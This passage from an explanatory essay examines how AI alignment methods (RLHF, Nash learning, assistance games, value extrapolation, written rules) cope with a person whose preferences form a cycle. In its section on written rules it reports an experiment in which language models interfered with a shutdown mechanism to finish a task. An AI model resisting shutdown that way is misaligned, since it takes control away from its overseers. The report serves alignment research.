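In this procedure the person chooses the repair, but the researcher still decides how to present the conflict. Participants saw an explanation of what the rule would have chosen instead. If the flat-hunter's explanation starts from A over B and B over C, it implies A over C. Her choice of C over A then looks like the mistake, and if she reverses it, flat A comes first. If the explanation starts from B over C and C over A, it implies B over A. Her choice of A over B then looks like the mistake, and if she reverses it, flat B comes first. The researcher also has to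 assume that her revised choices carry more authority than her original ones, a normative assumption that is reasonable when she has learned something in between.

### Keeping preferences that hold across framings

Economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that doesn't require people to revise their preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that the method separates the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", such as where a cake stands on a cafeteria counter. These conditions may affect her choice, but the analyst treats them as irrelevant to her welfare. The method ranks one object above another only if her preference stays the same when the conditions change.

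In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it valued it at a median of $7.12. Suppose one person would give both valuations, depending on whether they already had the mug. The method ranks the mug above $2 and below $10, but it doesn't rank the mug against $5, which falls between the two valuations.

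The method doesn't rank the flats either. In Bernheim and Rangel's formal version, one option beats another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The flat-hunter picks the less popular flat of each pair 30% of the time, so no flat beats any other. If she always chose in the same cycle, the result would depend on her choice from all three flats together. If she took A, her own choice would break the cycle, because she would have chosen A when C was available and C would no longer beat A. A would still beat B, and B would still beat C.

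To get more rankings out of the method, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people make when something impairs their attention or ability to process information. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Hunger might have distorted their judgement about the following week, or it might have reminded them how good a chocolate bar tastes to a hungry person. An analyst who discards the afternoon choices is deciding for the workers that the first explanation is correct.

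Infante and colleagues mainly criticise the stronger assumption that everyone has a full set of stable preferences underneath their mistakes. They imagine someone exactly like an ordinary man, Joe, but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Suppose Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. Nothing in the description implies that this other person would be unaffected by the cake's position, because he could reason perfectly and still find the cake more tempting at the front. They conclude that preference purification relies on a psychologically implausible "inner rational agent", trapped inside a shell of biases, whose coherent preferences economists hope to recover.

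They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, some households buy energy from one supplier when another sells the same energy for less, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. The prices determine which supplier is the better choice, but there is no similar standard for choosing correctly between an apple and a chocolate bar.

This objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, whose method can leave options unranked. It is a bigger problem when someone has to decide anyway. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt and colleagues for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model that includes distorted probabilities and a special aversion to losses, removes both, and recalculates what the patient would prefer. This always produces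 an answer, but only because the doctor assumes both features are errors. A patient who really does dread losing health more than they value gaining it would get the wrong treatment.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification against the charge that it needs an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on a reasoning process inside the person. This would answer the psychological objection, since purified preferences could be the ones a person ought to have. But it doesn't answer Thoma, because the flat-hunter's attitudes would fit together after any of the three repairs.

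### Predicting what people would want after reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on the wishes they would broadly share. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who picks box A because she thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense she wants box B, and predicting what she would choose if she knew this is enough to help her.

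The word "coherent" refers mainly to agreement between people, but Yudkowsky also considered conflict within one person. He called self-contradiction in someone's extrapolated wishes "muddle", and uncertainty about what those wishes would be "spread". Wishes with a lot of either would carry little weight. So if the flat-hunter still chose in circles after learning everything about the flats, the proposal would give the system little or no guidance about which one to rent, rather than force a ranking on her.

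The designer still has to decide what counts as an improvement in her thinking, and in what order the improvements happen. She might become attached to flat C if she spent the first month learning about daylight and health, and to flat A if she spent it learning about household debt. Her current wishes about how to reflect could help the designer decide, but they may be inconsistent too. The designer also can't check the prediction, because nobody has observed the idealised person. Centaur's difficulties with unfamiliar tasks suggest this is a serious problem for a system trained on ordinary behaviour.

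### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's goal, has also proposed a procedure for constructing one. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (Charlie Steiner, 2019) summarises it. The inputs are "partial preferences", simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each stored with the mental model the person was using when she made it. Some are about flats, and others are about her own preferences or how to resolve conflicts between them. The procedure sorts them into levels and starts with the most abstract. The results at each level can change how it combines the preferences below. The output is a utility function over entire histories of the world.

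Suppose the flat-hunter prefers flat A to B when she thinks about rent, B to C when she thinks about noise, and C to A when she thinks about daylight. She also says she doesn't want to be someone who overspends for a nice view. The procedure would consider this statement first and could use it to give daylight less weight. Her preference for C over A would then be overridden, and A would rank first. If she had no such view, the designer would have to supply a default. In a later exchange about his own work, Steiner credits Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are underdefined and that it is acceptable to pick a result that seems good to us.

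Steiner likes this outline more than most proposals but thinks it leaves the hardest parts unspecified. To extract a partial preference, an AI system must know which mental model the person was using, and working that out may already require a good general understanding of how people think. He also worries about starting at the top, because people often say things about abstract principles that would be disastrous if an AI system carried them out. The flat-hunter's remark about overspending might be a passing thought, but it would affect everything below it.

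Steiner also argues that training an AI system only to predict people won't find their values. Human values appear at a particular level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system with plenty of data and computing power can predict better by using finer detail, so training it to predict won't keep it at the level where people talk about health or friendship. A commenter replied that people can learn the values of foreigners whose brains encode things differently. Steiner answered that they probably do this by learning the concepts that foreigners use, and that people who agree about everyday cases can still reach very different conclusions about strange ones.

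The table compares the four procedures as they would apply to the flat-hunter alone.

| Procedure | What it uses | What someone else decides for her | Result for the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Her choices, a rule she accepts and her second thoughts | How to present the conflict | Whichever ranking she settles on, if any |
| Preferences that hold across framings | Her choices under different conditions | Which conditions are irrelevant, and which impair her | No ranking while her choices vary |
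| Coherent extrapolated volition | A prediction of her wishes after reflection | What counts as better thinking | A ranking only if reflection removes the cycle |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Partial preferences at several levels | How to combine them where she has no view | Always one ranking |

### How much theory of human error does this need?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether they first need a systematic theory of what people do wrong. Those who think they do want something like a much more general version of prospect theory, which would explain human inconsistencies well enough to show which preferences an AI system should respect. Without such a theory, they argue, the system can't even look for changes that satisfy some of a person's preferences better and none of them worse. For example, the flat-hunter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Moving her from A to C satisfies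 the last preference but conflicts with the first two taken together.

One example in this debate is a parent who loves both her children and chocolate. At any given moment, she is much more likely to be fed up with her children than with chocolate. An AI system should still give more weight to her love for her children, even though it is the less consistent preference, and it's hard to write a general rule that explains why.

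Other researchers doubt that anyone will find a theory that captures all these inconsistencies. They would prefer to assume only that people can answer questions, even if they answer the same question differently each time. They think the definition of an aligned system should also assume no more than this about people.

A complete theory of how people behave would include the parent's bad moods, but someone would still have to classify them as lapses. Assuming almost nothing about how people behave avoids relying on a false theory, but Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that a person's answers then can't identify her goal. This second position is more plausible if an aligned system doesn't need to identify a goal.

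### Are there true values to find?

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that researchers should stop looking for people's true values. People are physical systems, and inferring what they want requires choosing how to model them. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain, several models that assign them different values could be acceptable. A thermostat, for example, acts as though it wants the whole house at 20 degrees, but if someone blocks the upstairs vents, it acts as though it cares only about the ground floor. Both descriptions are useful in the right setting, and it would be odd to ask which one is the thermostat's real goal.

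Steiner still thinks some descriptions of a person are better than others. He calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone improves predictions of her behaviour across a wide range of situations enough to justify the added complexity. For example, trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. The flat-hunter presumably has a competent preference for paying less rent for the same flat. She has no competent preference about which flat should come first, because the rankings headed by A, B and C predict her choices equally well.

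The parent's liking for chocolate may be easier to predict than her love for her children, but it isn't more important, so competence can't be the whole answer. Steiner accepts that competence doesn't measure importance. He thinks an AI system should learn how people want it to model them, including which of their habits they regard as addictions or biases. This is circular, since the system has to interpret those wishes too, but Steiner says he finds that acceptable. He also wants the system to avoid creating situations in which reasonable models of people's preferences diverge. In the comments, he says he would trust a good system to look at the really strange possibilities and stay away from them. One commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technology.

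On a different account, people have beliefs about their own values and treat feelings of reward as evidence about them. The account starts from how people talk about discovering what they want, as when someone says she thought she wanted a career in law but realised it was her parents' idea. Suppose someone enjoys a dish and then learns that it is made of ant larvae. She feels disgusted and decides that she doesn't value it after all. Later she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect, so that reaction is weak evidence about this dish, and she partly restores her original opinion. She has reasoned like someone who sees a wet pavement, learns that the sprinkler was on, and becomes less confident that it rained.

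This approach doesn't require a finished set of values somewhere in a person's brain. Its proponents compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. There is no real apple, but viewers can still learn about the one on the screen and predict how it will look in the next frame. If half the screen turns blue, they will think the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed colour.

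Critics reply that without an independent fact about what a person values, nothing makes a conflicting preference a mistake instead of part of her values. Two people could have the same feelings and disagree about which ones reveal their values, and no further evidence would settle it. The proponents accept this and say that people's starting assumptions will sometimes decide the answer. Other critics think that a person who turns away from an old ambition has usually changed her values rather than discovered what they were all along.

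The difference affects what an AI system should do before the flat-hunter has made up her mind. If she is discovering a preference she already has, the system could try to work it out before she does and rent the flat. If she is still forming one, there may be no right answer yet, and the system would do better to give her time to decide.

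## Training AI on pairwise preferences that form a cycle

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons have to produce one policy, even if those comparisons contain cycles. They can fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score and so assumes that one ranking underlies the comparisons. Or they can fit a pairwise preference model, which predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. A pairwise model can represent a cycle, but its predictions don't determine which output the language model should produce, so developers need another step to get a policy from it.

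### One score per output

In the usual pipeline, developers fit scores to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjust the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Suppose r(y) is the score of output y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing it, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is then

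π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As the penalty gets smaller, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest score.

Suppose the outputs are the three flats and the comparisons come from the flat-hunter, who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the developers sample each pair equally often, every flat wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. Training then leaves the model unchanged, so if it chose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each before training, it will still do so afterwards. Yet she would pick C over its choice 64% of the time (counting a tie as half).

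The scores change if one pair appears eight times as often as each of the others.

| Pair sampled most | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Flat in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| A and B | 0 | −0.68 | −0.34 | A |
| B and C | −0.34 | 0 | −0.68 | B |
| C and A | −0.68 | −0.34 | 0 | C |

Her preferences are the same in every row. The difference arises because the best-fitting scores reproduce each output's average win rate in the training comparisons, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. When A and B are the most common pair, A wins 66% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 34%. The resulting order, A, C, B, matches her usual choice in only one of the three pairs. The reward model predicts that she will pick A over C 58% of the time, but she does so 30% of the time. Collecting more comparisons in the same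 proportions won't correct this error.

Such imbalances can easily arise because the outputs people compare often come from the language model itself. A model that produces A and B eight times as often as C will generate the proportions in the second row. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training on those scores would make it rent A more than 99% of the time. If the developers then collected new comparisons from the trained model, nearly all of them would involve A, which usually beats B and loses to C, so flat C would now come first. Munos and colleagues argue that developers who repeat the process need to relearn the reward model completely each time.

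Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, skips the separate reward model but keeps its assumption. Rearranging the formula above gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every output, so any policy implies a score for each output. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until they fit the comparisons as well as possible. With unlimited data on the flats, it would reach the same policy as the two-step method, and unequal sampling would affect it in the same way.

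### Solving a game instead

Munos and colleagues propose training a pairwise preference model and then computing a policy from it, which they call Nash learning from human feedback. With enough data on every pair, the pairwise model learns the flat-hunter's three percentages however often each pair appears. (With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.)

They get a policy by setting up a game. Two policies each produce an output, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its output. The aim is to find the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

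π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)].

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs for the flats are as follows.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Always B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Each flat a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

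Renting each flat a third of the time is the only policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Sampling one pair more often doesn't change this solution, because it doesn't change the percentages.

When the cycle is uneven, the game solution can favour the option that a reward model ranks last. Suppose, as in an earlier example, the flat-hunter picked A over B 80% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 60%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would rank A first, B second and C last. The game solution, based on the same choices, is to rent C 46% of the time, A 38% and B 15%. C does well because only B beats it, and B loses so heavily to A that a good opponent rarely uses B.

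The solution can be a single output rather than a mixture even when some preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, this happens exactly when a majority prefers that output to each of the others. If the flat-hunter found a flat D that she usually picked over each of A, B and C, the game solution would be to rent D every time, despite the cycle among the other three.

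A language model can produce too many outputs to list in a table, so developers have to approach the equilibrium by training. The language model produces one output and an opponent produces another. The preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first, and training makes that output more likely when the probability is high and less likely when it is low. If the opponent were always the best reply to the latest policy, training could go from A to C to B and back to A without settling. One remedy is to average all the past policies, but storing that many large language models takes a lot of memory.

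Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a single opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model. A penalty for moving away from the starting model guarantees that the game has only one equilibrium. For a simplified version that stores a separate probability for every output, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to this equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to one over the number of steps. The penalty pulls the equilibrium towards the starting model, so the flats would get exactly a third each only if the starting model already gave them equal probability or the penalty was negligible.

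The guarantee also applies only before the system picks an output. Whichever flat it rents, there is another that the flat-hunter would choose over that one 70% of the time.

### One person's cycle or many people's

Most alignment research on cycles is about groups. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking, and that cycles appear only when developers pool people's answers. In the simplest case, three equal groups hold the three rankings that Jim's adviser held on different days, so two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

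If everyone answers every question without error, pooling their answers can't produce the flat-hunter's percentages. The condition for mixtures of rankings applies to groups too, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, and hers add up to 210%. But annotators usually see only some of the pairs. Suppose people who rank the outputs A, B, C compare A with B, people who rank them B, C, A compare B with C, and people who rank them C, A, B compare C with A. The pooled data will then form a perfect cycle, with 100% agreement on each pair. So a cycle in a pooled dataset is weak evidence that any individual's choices form a cycle.

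Munos and colleagues argue for the game solution on the grounds that, when people disagree, a mixture of outputs reflects their diversity better than a single output does. In one of their examples, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. A tiny change in their sizes makes a fully optimised reward-based policy switch entirely from one output to another, while the game solution barely changes. The argument is reasonable for groups, because each group gets some of what it wants, but it doesn't carry over to the flat-hunter, who is one person choosing one flat and has no minority to protect.

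Combining several criteria can produce cycles, just as combining several people's preferences can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and treats each measure as a vote on which of two models is better. It finds that cycles are widespread across the subjects of a well-known knowledge test. However, it counts a subject as cyclic if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models, which makes cycles easy to find.

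### How often the data contain cycles

Theory suggests that cycles in pooled preferences should be common when there are many outputs. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three outputs produce a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of outputs grows. The proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a model in which no output is overwhelmingly better than another. When there is a cycle, a reward model can't rank every pair as the majority does. But a single cycle among thousands of comparisons is enough to satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show that cycles affect many of the choices that matter.

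Real human data are hard to check for cycles, because a cycle among three options can show up in one person's preferences only if that person labels all three pairs. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes collecting all three labels from the same annotator to measure how consistent that annotator is, which costs less than asking the same questions again.

Large datasets often infer preferences from scores instead of asking people to compare answers directly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. Nearly all come from a collection based on votes on comments on sites such as Reddit, which treats a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Each comment has only one score, so these comparisons can't form a cycle even if every voter's preferences do.

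There is better evidence on AI judges, the language models that many developers use instead of human annotators. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from three systems at a time. Jahan and colleagues tested three other judges.

| Judge | How often its preferences were circular | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
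| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Jahan and colleagues treat some triples as untestable. All five judges are old models as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

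Some of these cycles come from a bias towards answers in a particular position. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three systems were about equally good, as one would expect if many of them came from close comparisons. When Xu and colleagues averaged its judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 systems.

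Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgements. A judge that always preferred the longer answer, for example, would never produce a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing pairs were more accurate when they reasoned step by step, but also produced more cycles.

Agreement with people is a separate measure. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested matched the human choice 68 to 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the study used only one person per language, it can't show how often people agree with each other.

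Individual annotators can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at two datasets in which the same annotators had rated identical or similar items on a 100-point scale. In one, an annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. These ratings are unstable rather than cyclic, but they show that a reward model's training data can be unreliable even if the data fit a ranking.

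### Whether pairwise methods help

Pairwise models can learn cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both test this on cycles made from a public dataset that rates each answer on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers compared each pair of answers on a different quality, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on a third quality. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, some groups also included a fourth answer that beat the other three. The models first learned to recognise that answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. One model with too few dimensions never learned the cycle. Because the researchers built the cycles themselves, these tests don't show how much this ability helps on ordinary human data.

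Munos and colleagues tested whole policies on a summarisation task, with another language model as the judge. About 60% of the time, the judge preferred their best Nash-MD policy to one trained with a reward model. But other settings of the same algorithm did worse than the reward-based policy, and one lost to it 72% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the comparison isn't meant to show either approach is better, partly because the two rely on different learned models.

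Many developers have kept reward models and tried to clean the data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats a Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly circular. Its pipeline corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model. *ELSPR* (2025) similarly filters circular judgements out of the data used to train AI judges. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling. But for the flat-hunter, it would mean using the trusted reward model to choose one of the three repairs from the previous section.

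Balanced sampling is a simpler improvement. AI developers often rank systems by comparing each one with the same baseline, so the order can depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues instead compared every system with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Single scores worked well here because the judge's cycles mostly averaged out. For a single prompt with an even cycle like the flat-hunter's, balanced sampling would only produce a tie.

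### An unbeaten policy can still repeat mistakes

Nash learning removes the assumption that people's choices fit one ranking, but it still treats every choice as evidence of what the AI system should do. The flat-hunter's choices fit both the theory that daylight distracts her from flat A and the theory that rent distracts her from flat B. The game and its solution are the same under both theories. That solution is to rent a flat at random, which gives her the wrong one two times in three.

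Mistakes that don't form a cycle can do more damage, because they are harder to notice in the comparisons. If the keyboard is worth only $30 to the shopper who usually buys it for $40 after seeing a high number, a pairwise model will still correctly predict that she usually chooses to buy it. The game solution is then to buy it every time, so an AI system that follows it will make her mistake more often than she does. A reward model has the same problem, since it gives buying the higher score.

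One reply is that a choice someone makes 75% of the time is still a real, if weak, preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person is weighing relevant considerations differently on different occasions. They reject it when she has no opinion, or when the wording of the question determines her answer, and they point out that the percentages alone don't show which case applies. Repeating and rewording questions can help identify unstable answers. But the shopper might give the same answer every time she sees the high number, and a developer would still have to decide whether the number had misled her.

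## What each approach to alignment needs from a model of people

Approaches to alignment need different things from a model of people, and they fail in different ways when the model can't provide them. A system that copies the shopper only has to predict that she will buy the keyboard. A system that tries to get her what she really wants has to decide whether the high number misled her, and so whether to treat the purchase as a goal or as a mistake.

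### Copying people or seeking their approval

A system that imitates people needs to predict them well, but it doesn't need to find a coherent goal in their behaviour. If it acted for the flat-hunter, it would pick A over B 70% of the time, just as she does, and the cycle in her choices wouldn't be a problem. Poor predictions would make it act unlike her, especially in situations its training data didn't cover. It would also repeat her mistakes, even if its predictions were perfect.

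An approval-based system considers several possible actions, predicts how highly a person would rate each one, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. This can work better than imitation, because people often recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of. The ratings don't have to come from a coherent goal, but without one the result can depend on how the system presents the options. Suppose the flat-hunter lives in flat B and the system proposes one move at a time. She is 70% likely to approve each move, first from B to A, then from A to C, and then from C back to B. If she approves all three, she will have paid for three removals to end up where she started. She would surely reject that plan if she saw all of it at once. Asking her about whole plans would prevent the loop, but it wouldn't show which flat she should live in.

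Predictions of approval also have to stay accurate when nobody is there to approve. Commenters debate this under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post about whether advanced AI systems will use concepts that people would recognise. One commenter imagines a system that learns to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. It might model his beliefs, but if it models the world in terms of fundamental physics, it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of his room. Both methods give the same answers until he leaves, when the second will predict the noises of an empty room.

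Another commenter replied that developers test models on data held back from training, and that a company would have a strong financial incentive to fix a model that failed like this. The first commenter answered that the held-back data come from the same setting as the training data, and that after deployment the philosopher's judgements are never made, so the predictions can't be checked against them. The example is extreme, but ordinary models can fail similarly. Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices after Liu and Ding replaced the instructions.

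### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes AI systems that try to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what those preferences are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list his three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
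2. At first, it is uncertain what they are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Assistance games express these principles mathematically. A person and a machine share one utility function, but only the person knows it. In an influential version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine can act immediately, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

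Suppose an assistant could sign a lease for someone. Signing is worth 10 units if the flat suits her and −10 if it doesn't, and not signing is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of signing immediately and of asking her first.

| Assistant's confidence that the flat suits her | Sign now | Ask, if she never misjudges | Ask, if she misjudges 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
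| 90% | 8 | 9 | 6 |

If she never misjudges, asking is better in both rows, because she blocks only the bad leases. If she misjudges 30% of the time, asking is still better when the assistant is 60% confident, but not when it is 90% confident. At that error rate, the assistant in this example does best to ask her only when its confidence is between 30% and 70%. Above 70%, it signs without asking, and below 30%, it does nothing.

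Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result for assistants that learn from people's stated preferences. A fully rational person always keeps control, but a person who reasons imperfectly can keep control only if the assistant explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. An assistant that treats its best guess as certain has no reason to ask her.

An assistance game needs a coherent goal, though the assistant doesn't have to know it in advance, and an error model that links the person's choices to that goal. Both requirements cause problems with the flat-hunter. Suppose an assistant assumes the Bradley–Terry model and sees the same number of choices for each pair of flats. As the data grow, it will become increasingly certain that all three flats are equally good for her, even though she clearly favours one flat over the other in each pair. It will then expect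 to gain nothing by asking her which one to rent.

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid. Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while recognising that these predictions are very uncertain and incomplete. He calls the results predictive preference models, but they do a different job from a model like Centaur, which predicts a person's next choice and is right if the person makes that choice. A prediction of the life someone would prefer is right only if there is a life they would prefer, and their choices are just evidence about it.

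### Maximising an inferred utility function

Ambitious value learning needs the most from a model of people. The system infers a utility function and maximises it, so it needs a coherent goal and an error model good enough to find that goal. Accurate predictions can't make up for a wrong error model. If the inferred function overrates some outcomes, a powerful system will tend to pursue those outcomes.

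The form of the reward function can also cause errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that standard reward functions add up rewards for separate moments, so they can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of each moment includes what the person promised earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possible error models by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this view, decisions people make after longer thought are better evidence of what they want. The assumption is much more plausible than the theory that people pursue the opposite of their goals, and it may help to exclude such theories. But it is still a normative assumption, and it can be hard to apply. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues,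 people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. A system that gave more weight to slow decisions would give more weight to those departures, which may show only that the choice was difficult.

### Written rules and social roles

Developers can also write down how a system should behave. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains language models to follow a written list of principles. A rule such as "never sign a lease without the tenant's consent" doesn't require anyone to find a goal in the flat-hunter's choices. But the system still has to predict what people mean by the words and the results of its actions.

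Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals and then deciding whether the action serves those goals. An instruction to be helpful to the flat-hunter therefore raises the same difficulty as an instruction to maximise her utility, unless the developer spells out what helping her involves.

Written rules can also conflict with each other or with the task. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving some rules, such as obeying an order to shut down, absolute priority. With ordinary utilities, a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. If the penalty for ignoring the order is 1,000 units, a task worth 1,001 will justify ignoring it. Benavoli and colleagues instead use utilities that work like alphabetical order. The system first compares actions by whether they obey the order, and considers the task only to break ties.

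A trained model may not follow such an ordering. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence over users' requests.

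Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. The standards for an AI letting agent might require it to state the full rent, show every flat that meets the client's requirements, and leave the decision to her. The agent can meet these standards despite her cycle, because none of them depends on which flat is best.

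They also argue that people are typically willing to weigh their values against each other within a single context, so a utility function can represent their preferences there. The flat-hunter is an exception, because her choices form a cycle even within the single narrow task of choosing a flat. Role-based standards can handle this as long as she makes the decision. They help less when the role requires deciding on someone else's behalf, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient, or when the people affected can't agree on the standards.

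| Approach | What it must predict | Does it need a coherent goal? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What the person would do | No | It acts unlike her in new situations |
| Approval | How she would rate each action | No, but the ratings must favour one action | Her approval leads in circles, or nobody is there to correct a bad prediction |
| Assistance games | How her choices reflect her preferences | Yes, though it may be uncertain | The assistant stops asking too soon |
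| Inferred utility function | How her choices reflect her preferences | Yes | The system pursues a goal she doesn't have |
| Written rules | What the rules mean and what actions lead to | Only if a rule refers to her goals | The system misreads the rules, or they conflict |
| Social roles | The same as for written rules | Not for her as a whole | People disagree about the role, or it requires a decision on her behalf |

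### Can an AI be aligned with someone who has no overall goal?

The main argument for a coherent target is that an AI system can't outperform people without a standard for what counts as better. For example, an AI architect could design thousands of buildings that nobody has lived in. It can't learn which is best by copying human architects, and residents can't compare every pair. If the preferences it infers from residents form cycles, there may be no best building, and each design could look better than the last without any overall progress.

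The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* includes a more radical version of this argument. It began when Steiner, author of the series *Reducing Goodhart*, used his comparison between people and thermostats to argue that intelligence alone wouldn't align an AI system with people. He argued that a superintelligent AI would have to choose between several acceptable accounts of what people want, just as people have to choose between accounts of what a thermostat wants.

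Another commenter thought the comparison failed because some situations are clearly incompatible with a person's goals, whereas nothing settles which imaginary situations would satisfy a thermostat's goal. Steiner answered that although it is easy to say what a given goal requires, it is hard to say which goal a person has. For example, he drives despite the risk. He may want above all to survive and drive only because he has a poor feel for statistics, or he may have a more complicated goal that makes the risk worthwhile. He said he would also move to a new city and make new friends, knowing that this would in some sense make him a different person.

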